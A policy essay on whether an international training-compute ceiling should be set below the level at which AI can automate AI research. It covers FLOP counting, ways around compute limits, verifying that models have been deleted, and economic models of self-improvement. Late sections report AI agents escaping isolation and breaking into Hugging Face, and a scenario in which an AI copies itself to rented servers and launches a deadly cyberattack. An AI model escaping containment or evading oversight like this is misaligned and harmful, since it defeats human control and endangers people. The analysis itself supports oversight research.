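# Automated AI research as the threshold for an international limit on training compute

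## What is a training-compute ceiling, and what is automated AI research?

A training-compute ceiling is a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a single AI model. Automated AI research means AI systems developing better AI by finding ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Some researchers and campaigners want an international treaty to set the ceiling below the level at which models could do much of AI research themselves. They argue that past that level, each generation of AI may speed up the development of the next, and attempts to control the process from outside may fail.

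### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Most of the rules for counting FLOP concern pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that software splits text into) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Post-training then adjusts the model further, using either examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed.

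A rule of thumb gives the cost of pre-training. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, writes it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six reflects how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

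6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P is the number of active parameters.

Someone who can see the chips but not the model can use a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, training the model above takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or roughly a month on 5,000 chips. An inspector can therefore check a developer's account of a model against hardware records. The Commission allows an error of 30% in either method, which is small when the figures in dispute differ by factors of ten.

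FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. A developer can reach a large total on a small cluster by running it for a long time. Sixteen H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.) Some proposals therefore limit the speed of computing clusters as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^20 FLOP per second as an example of such a limit.

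There is less agreement on which compute to count than on how to calculate it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning, the usual form of post-training at the time, took around 1% of pre-training compute, and developers repeat it so often that measuring each round would be burdensome. They accepted that post-training improvements could add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The Commission instead counts all compute used to build capability before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that the developer later discards.

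Counting only pre-training compute makes less sense now than it did before 2024, because developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits that method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, which AI research draws on heavily. A ceiling on pre-training alone would do little to restrict those skills, so MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit on post-training.

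### Why the same FLOP buys more each year

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training recipes and ways to choose data. This algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. The definition in an early treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), covers both reductions in the resources an advanced system requires and improvements in what AI can do.

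MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent pace is much faster. Even at threefold, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would start at a tenth of the compute that capability needs, but after two years the requirement would have fallen almost to the ceiling. Heim and Koessler also cite a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.1 years for AI chips, which lets more people afford a training run of a given size but doesn't improve the resulting model.

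Drafters have proposed two responses to algorithmic progress. One is to keep lowering the ceiling. Miotti's draft requires a review at least once a year, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel that would adjust the figure whenever a new model matches the best earlier test results with less compute. The other is to slow algorithmic progress through research restrictions, which are treaty rules that forbid or require a license for research that would make AI more capable or the ceiling less effective. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists continued algorithmic progress and the spread of hardware among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all.

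### The research loop

Algorithmic progress comes from a loop of idea, code, experiment and analysis. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it were trained on easy texts before hard ones. The researcher writes code to reorder the training data, trains one small model on the old order and another on the new, and compares their scores. The researcher then judges whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and, if not, whether to try the idea again or drop it.

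In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, sorts the abilities needed for automated AI research into two groups. Software engineering means writing code to design and run experiments, and "research taste" means deciding which experiments are worth running. IFP finds rapid improvement in both but firmer evidence for engineering. Salvaggio, who doubts that self-improvement is near, considers current AI agents weak in research taste: they do badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed.

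Automation is partial when AI does some of this work and people do the rest, and full when research would go on at least as fast with no people doing it. Both kinds directly affect only one input to research, the labour of researchers. Research also needs data and computing power, because every trial model occupies chips for hours or weeks. A company that could copy its best researcher ten thousand times would still have to ration experiments. Much of the dispute over automated research is about how far extra labour speeds up progress when the stock of chips stays the same. IFP allows that even full automation might only keep the present trend going.

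A ceiling on each model's training compute does not limit most of this activity. The Commission's method for counting compute excludes exploratory research whose benefit comes only through "lessons learnt by humans", as well as failed experiments in generating training data. A laboratory could run thousands of small trials, each far below the ceiling, without adding to the total for the model that eventually benefits from them. The Commission's wording is also hard to apply to experiments that AI agents design and learn from, since humans need not be the ones who learn from them.

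### Why drafters limit FLOP and not capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, limits the number of operations used to train a model. Treaty drafters fear what a model might be able to do, and MIRI says it would prefer to limit capability directly. But a developer can test what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests look only for the dangers that somebody has thought of.

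Training compute has neither problem. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens, and Heim and Koessler point out that companies estimate total compute carefully before they start, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can check it too, since a cloud provider can report how many chips ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly for controlling AI through its hardware, because large clusters are detectable, their use is quantifiable, an authority can deny people access to chips in a way it can't with ideas, and the supply chain runs through few companies.

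The weakness is that compute is only indirectly related to danger. Heim and Koessler describe how training compute predicts loss (the model's error in predicting text), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise. An ability can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the harm a capability does depends on who attacks and how well others defend. The relationship between compute and loss is the best studied, and researchers have measured "scaling laws" for it. But MIRI notes that these laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and that a loss figure means little until someone relates it to real-world performance. So nobody can calculate how many FLOP it takes to train an automated AI researcher, and MIRI calls its own choice of ceiling a gamble.

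Developers can also gain capability in ways that a count of training compute leaves out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the Commission leaves the large model's training out of the small one's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among several routes around a FLOP limit and quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who judged fixed limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Another route is inference. A model that uses far more computation on each question can often answer harder ones, so a model trained below the limit might come to match one trained above it, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. This gain has limits. A model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, might be unable to use most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times the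 usual amount for inference. Counting inference would not fix the rule, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model.

Heim and Koessler think Hooker's criticism lacks nuance, but they defend compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out which models to examine, then use tests to decide what happens next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against using compute figures to make high-stakes decisions directly. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things equal, stricter requirements should have higher compute thresholds.

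A treaty ceiling goes against all of this advice. It is about as strict as a requirement can be, and MIRI would set it at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act requires notification and testing. Supporters of a ceiling and those who would use compute only as a filter describe the link between compute and capability in much the same way, but they disagree about whether anyone could correct a mistake. A filter is enough if later tests catch a dangerous model while people can still withdraw it. But if some models could not be withdrawn once trained, a crude measure available before training is more useful than a precise one available afterwards, and a low limit makes sense as a safety margin. The case for using FLOP in an outright ban depends heavily on the premise that such models are possible, for which the scaling laws provide no evidence.

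### From Good's machine to the 2026 letter

The worry about self-improving machines is much older than the idea of limiting compute. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote about it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion is less certain than he claimed, because it requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, or at least not so much harder that the process stalls.

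The argument here assumes less than Good's, since AI would need to excel only at AI research and could remain poor at much else. Good also reached a very different practical conclusion, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. By 1998, according to an assistant, Good suspected that the machine would lead to human extinction.

Compute ceilings first appeared in draft treaties in 2023. Miotti's draft of that year started from 10^24 FLOP and described the measure as an imperfect proxy. Later drafts have varied widely, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) records strict ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Miotti's draft bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, but automated research was not yet the main concern, and the draft mentions AI development only as one of the fields in which a superintelligence might outdo people.

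In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the companies that make the most capable AI models signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to deliberately control how fast it advances. According to IFP, the letter rests on three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating their research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. The request could cover many policies besides a training-compute ceiling. IFP's own version of pacing would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does now.

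## Why put the line at automated AI research?

The argument for setting the limit at automated AI research is that governments may be less able to restrain AI once that point is passed. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, makes this argument most fully in *The Closing Window*, which examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He lists fifteen pathways in four groups: losing track of chips, training limits that stop working, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. The five he rates as almost impossible to reverse are continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run and copy itself without people. A model that automates AI research would count as dangerous under his definition, and it would also speed up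 algorithmic progress.

His argument comes down to five premises:

1. A model that can automate AI research can produce models with every later danger.
2. Nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.
3. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running a copy takes only a few.
4. No state can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.
5. Rules on human researchers lose their force once AI can do the researchers' work.

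If all five hold, governments can prevent such a model by monitoring a limited number of large data centres. Once it exists, they would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, wherever those are.

### What an automated researcher could build

Many AI researchers accept the first premise. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 of the interviews, the reason was that it would amplify all the other risks. The sample was not random. Of the 182 people invited, those who agreed may well take the subject more seriously than those who didn't.

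Some dangers could come before automated AI research, since a model might be good at attacking computer networks while still poor at research. Others might follow it slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI agents can quickly test a change to AI software, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory results. A dangerous successor would also have to be trained, on chips that could still be monitored under a treaty. The case for this line is therefore strongest if automated research cuts the compute needed for dangerous models faster than governments can lower the limit. That depends on whether automation causes runaway progress.

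The argument also depends on how much of the research is automated. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. That definition includes models that do a large share of the research but not all of it. Such a model may be enough for a well-staffed laboratory, because people can do whatever the model can't. But a laboratory like that has employees and a large data centre, so governments can find it. The fear that thieves could run a few stolen copies beyond anyone's reach depends on the model being much closer to full automation, because the thieves wouldn't have the staff to do the rest.

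In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) separate these two situations. They set one threshold where AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research. They set another where agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. They think AI may never cross this second threshold. They define "little compute" as anything under 100 times what frontier developers use for training, and that limit is far above what a thief could hide.

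### Finding out too late

The second premise, which is also MIRI's reason for limiting FLOP, is sound for any single model but less convincing for a series of them. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that people treat self-improvement as all or nothing when it looks "much more gradual". Clymer and colleagues think growing automation is unlikely to surprise developers, who can track how much code the agents write, how long a task the agents can handle, and how much staff say the agents help them. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, tests on one model provide some evidence about the next, and a regulator could limit the size of each step. Chan and colleagues include a limit of this kind among their options for policymakers.

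A treaty partner would find it harder than the developer to see most of these signs, because they appear inside companies. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The Chinese government can't base its security on what employees of a Californian company have noticed. Barnett would require developers to report capabilities to their governments, but he also thinks benchmarks miss too much to support clear limits. The second premise is therefore stronger if it covers only what rival states can know, rather than what anyone can know.

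### A few chips or a few hundred thousand

Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. Published figures for an open model support his number for running one. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 500 gigabytes when compressed. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so the model's parameters would fit on three of those chips.

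Someone with a stolen model and one rack of chips would seem to lack the computing power to run either enough copies of the model or the experiments that AI research requires. AI research uses enormous amounts of computing power, most of it for things other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training.

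The workforce turns out to be the easier part. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers an AI company could simulate by dividing the tokens it can generate in a day by the tokens a model produces on a task that takes a person a working day, about 500,000. The same division works for one rack. Epoch AI's figures for long, agent-style requests come to about 10,000 tokens per second per rack, or 900 million a day:

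900,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 1,800 researcher-days of work per day.

The result could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes a model that matches human experts and needs no more computing power to run than Kimi K2.6. Even so, a single rack might do the work of a large research department, though it would lack computing power for experiments.

The best evidence is mixed on how much algorithmic research depends on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama and DeepSeek, two leading families of open models. About half would still have been possible for researchers with no more than eight H100 chips. One was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, whose inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. But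 the catalogue understates the compute required, since it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used in experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year.

An idea found with little compute may also need large training runs to deliver most of its benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest came from improvements that help more as training runs grow, above all the transformer. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth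 to reach a better one. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but most of the benefit went to people with far more. New algorithms could do more for small runs if large ones became impossible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that an AI working with fixed compute might develop algorithms that make increasingly good use of small runs.

The gap between training and inference is real, but a state is a more worrying case than a thief with one rack. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a government that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. The cluster would draw about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. It would be too small for a quick frontier training run, but plenty for a secret research programme if AI systems did the research.

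### Deletion without proof

Barnett explains that if a government agreed to destroy a dangerous model, its rivals would have no good reason to believe it had done so. The weights (the file of parameters that makes up a trained model) of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save versions along the way. Tamper-proof logs would not prove that no copy remained, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer is better placed than anyone to try. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. A rival that can't rule out a hidden copy has a strong reason to keep one too.

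This is the best supported of the five premises, but states might still be able to control a model by confining it instead of deleting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in the data centre that trained them, and perhaps a few others, and monitoring those sites closely. They warn that this "may be the only chance to monitor inference". Confinement would have to start before training ended, with security that could withstand the most capable intelligence services and that the other side could check. They expect such security to take many years to build.

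States could also monitor for use of the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how methods for verifying training could extend to large-scale inference. A copy running on a few chips would escape such checks, but if large-scale research needs big experiments, it would be of limited use without more hardware.

Even if a developer completely deleted its model, others would still be free to build an equivalent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that capabilities appearing at the frontier are likely to be widely available within a year. Unless a treaty stopped all other developers from training a similar model, the deletion would delay its capabilities by only a few months.

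### Rules written for people

Barnett suggests enforcing research restrictions by keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. The method is intrusive but feasible, because few people can advance the frontier and others would notice if many of them disappeared to join a secret programme. It stops working if a government can replace these researchers with copies of a model.

Automated researchers still run on chips, so inspectors could monitor the chips instead of people, but they would have trouble telling AI research from other work. Scher and Thiergart consider classifying a data centre's work by outward signs such as power draw and network traffic, which may be enough to distinguish training from inference. But a model answering questions about sport looks much the same from outside as one answering questions about cybersecurity. To spot forbidden research, inspectors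 would have to see the model's inputs and outputs, the information companies and governments are least willing to share.

Developers could also build models that refuse to help anyone break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, and perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would not help much if a model were stolen, because whoever took it could retrain it.

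Rules on researchers would also weaken well before full automation. Each task that AI takes over lets a smaller, less conspicuous team do the same work, so the loss described in the fifth premise would be gradual.

### A line nobody can see

Barnett admits that his pathways have no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows before training what abilities a model will have, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development without human help. Governments may learn where such a point was only after passing it. He infers that they should act early, but his proposals fall well short of a ceiling on training compute. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow AI capabilities, and start diplomacy. These steps would keep a halt possible while imposing a fairly small burden.

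MIRI draws a stronger conclusion from the same uncertainty. It compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far off it is, and who ought to "slam on the brakes". The analogy assumes that the cliff exists and that stopping does little harm. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that favours being able to restrain AI, argues that international restraint tends to concentrate power, may give authoritarian governments an advantage, and may build up unused progress that later hits a society unprepared for it. Not knowing where the danger begins is therefore a good reason to make preparations that do little harm, but a weaker reason to impose a ban with these risks.

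Others conclude that a line nobody can locate is a poor basis for a treaty. Field and colleagues found their interviewees divided over "red lines", meaning limits that trigger a drastic response, while almost all favoured transparency. One interviewee, a forecaster, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A limit based on a test score is easy to enforce but may have little to do with runaway progress. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger directly but is very hard to apply. Another interviewee thought AI might automate research without much consequence, in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress for nothing. Clymer and colleagues call their own thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

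Supporters of a ceiling can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that states would only have to agree on how many operations went into training a model, not on whether it could automate research. One interviewee described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a rule like that suits a treaty between governments that distrust each other.

The objection still applies to the choice of number, since nobody can show that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low enough or that 10^25 would be too high. It is also unclear what evidence would justify raising the ceiling. Any state disadvantaged by it would have a continuing reason to reopen the question, and the other parties would have no measurement to cite in response.

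### Already passed, or not yet the last chance?

One could argue that existing AI systems already meet Barnett's definition, which covers any model that can substantially aid the development of dangerous successors, or that someone could modify to do so. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Barnett nevertheless treats existing systems as safe to keep running, and gives no figure for "substantially". Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

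If AI can already automate AI research, a ceiling would still prevent the training of better automated researchers, but it would not stop existing ones from working on algorithms. MIRI's draft allows continued use of models that predate the agreement, including those trained above the ceiling, on the assumption that they are not yet dangerous in this way. Without that assumption, a treaty would have to require monitoring of inference from its first day, and the ceiling would lose one of its main advantages, that it leaves ordinary use of AI alone.

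The opposite view is that governments could still stop after automated research begins. Chan and colleagues want them to prepare ways to slow or pause it, for example by arranging with data-centre operators to halt particular workloads, or by keeping the systems on networks with no outside connection. Some scenario writers would also place a pause after this point. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario that they present as plausible but not as a forecast. AI has already replaced people in much of AI research when one system escapes, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Governments delete every copy, and the United States and China then agree to restrict new training runs.

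They also doubt that today's verification methods would still work in such a world. Current plans for protecting data centres assume that the worst attack would involve about 1,000 skilled people and a billion dollars. After automation, a state might attack with 100,000 AI workers at or above expert level. AI could also strengthen the defence, but many safeguards are built into hardware, which takes years to replace. Containment has already failed on a smaller scale. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

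A later stop would therefore depend on having the right equipment in place beforehand. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to add secure monitoring processors to existing chips, and two to five years to bring better-protected chips into general use. If automated research arrived before then, states might have no option but to switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which Barnett describes as a last resort.

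## Would automated research lead to rapid self-improvement?

The faster AI improves once AI systems do the research, the less time governments would have to react. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, years of progress could fit into months. If ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, progress slows again. Researchers usually weigh these two forces with a model economists developed to explain how new ideas drive economic growth.

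### A model of the loop

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given stock of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A is then

growth rate = c × L^a × A^(−b)

where c is a constant, a measures how much extra labour helps, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

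While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in step with A. Their growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a−b), so progress speeds up if a is greater than b. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = a/b is the "returns to research effort".

Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, so that r = 1.2. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1), so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, the next doubling takes half as long as the first if r is 1.2, and twice as long if r is 0.8.

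Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how sharply depends on the difference between a and b. Chan and colleagues use a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from today's pace, at which better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, and calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the same calculation gives about five years. By then software would have to be ten billion times more efficient, and it might reach physical limits first.

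Even if r is below 1, full automation could speed up software progress, because it would also bring a sudden jump in labour, which these calculations leave out. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions. If labour increased a thousandfold, the pace of software progress would immediately rise about sixteenfold, even with a = 0.4. Software would have to improve a trillionfold before diminishing returns brought the pace back to where it began. If automation causes no such speed-up, the reason must be something the equation omits, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

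### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the available evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Its central values of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21). The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions behind the whole debate shakier than most people realise.

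The estimates measure research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. A more serious problem is that compute grew along with the workforce in the years studied. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, and would shrink if the stock of chips stayed the same. This may be why the average value of a is as high as 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Economists normally assume that a is at most 1, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

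Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates ignore improvements in post-training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines whether the loop can already sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. It estimates the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources that go into research have both roughly tripled each year. Those resources include compute, so the return to labour alone would be lower. With a return of 1, a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency has to raise research productivity at least 2.7-fold to keep the loop going. That rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines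 many benchmarks, so each point must make research about 15% more productive.

The paper estimates that the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from AI. A figure of 15% a point would require a gain of about ninefold, and even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

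But the margin depends heavily on the inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate, and the paper also cites a 2026 estimate of a tenfold rise each year. Changing only this input would double the return to research and cut the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But the resources going into research have probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The public figures are too rough to rule out that the loop already sustains itself, although the paper's best guess is that it doesn't.

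### Could a shortage of compute stop it?

Since researchers need chips to test their ideas, sceptics argue that beyond some point extra AI researchers would simply wait for experiments to finish. Economists describe such limits with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function, which here is

Y = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of research, K the compute for experiments and L the amount of labour, all set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.5 that limit is (½)^(−2) = 4, so unlimited AI labour would make research at most four times faster. With ρ = −0.2 the limit is (½)^(−5) = 32.

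The formula gives these speeds, relative to today, when the compute for experiments stays fixed:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The limit also depends on the equal weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter, because companies today are shorter on good researchers than on chips, the limit for ρ = −0.5 would be 16 instead of 4. With a weight of three quarters, it would be 1.8.

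Most of the values of ρ in this debate come from other industries. Epoch AI, in a sceptical post, used a 2014 estimate of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machinery. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed-up of about six. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to that post and gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates in general. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

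Forethought's note gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and fast AI workers might reorganise in days. Finally, more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips.

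A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that the compute these need doesn't fall, because companies use each efficiency gain to build bigger models. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly depend on experiments of that size, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, since total compute grew rapidly throughout that decade.

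Forethought's note concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that bottlenecks would matter only late in the process. The estimate of ρ rests largely on a judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. Forethought based this judgement on reasoning about what researchers could do with abundant labour and on conversations with some of them. The claim about bottlenecks is somewhat optimistic about the early stages because, as the table shows, a ρ of −0.2 already cuts the speed-up to a third of what it would be with a ρ of zero once labour has grown a thousandfold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, with no new hardware.

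In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute can replace labour in AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared the price of compute with researchers' wages. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute becomes relatively cheap, it can probably replace labour. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern and estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58. Any value above 1 means that neither input sets a hard limit.

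They then allowed for the growing size of frontier models, and the result reversed. The cost of an experiment near the frontier had risen faster than wages, and companies kept paying for it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs that year, which suggests a very different split. The assumption weakens the second result most, because it fixes in advance the number of frontier-sized experiments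 that each company could run. Without better data from the companies, the choice between the two results depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at a large scale.

### Work that AI can't do, and work that takes time

Extra copies of an AI researcher don't help with tasks that the AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research as a set of tasks that must all get done, some of which only people can do. More efficient software provides more AI labour for the tasks that AI already handles, while more capable software reduces the number of tasks that still need people. If software became steadily more efficient without becoming more capable, the human tasks would soon limit the pace of research.

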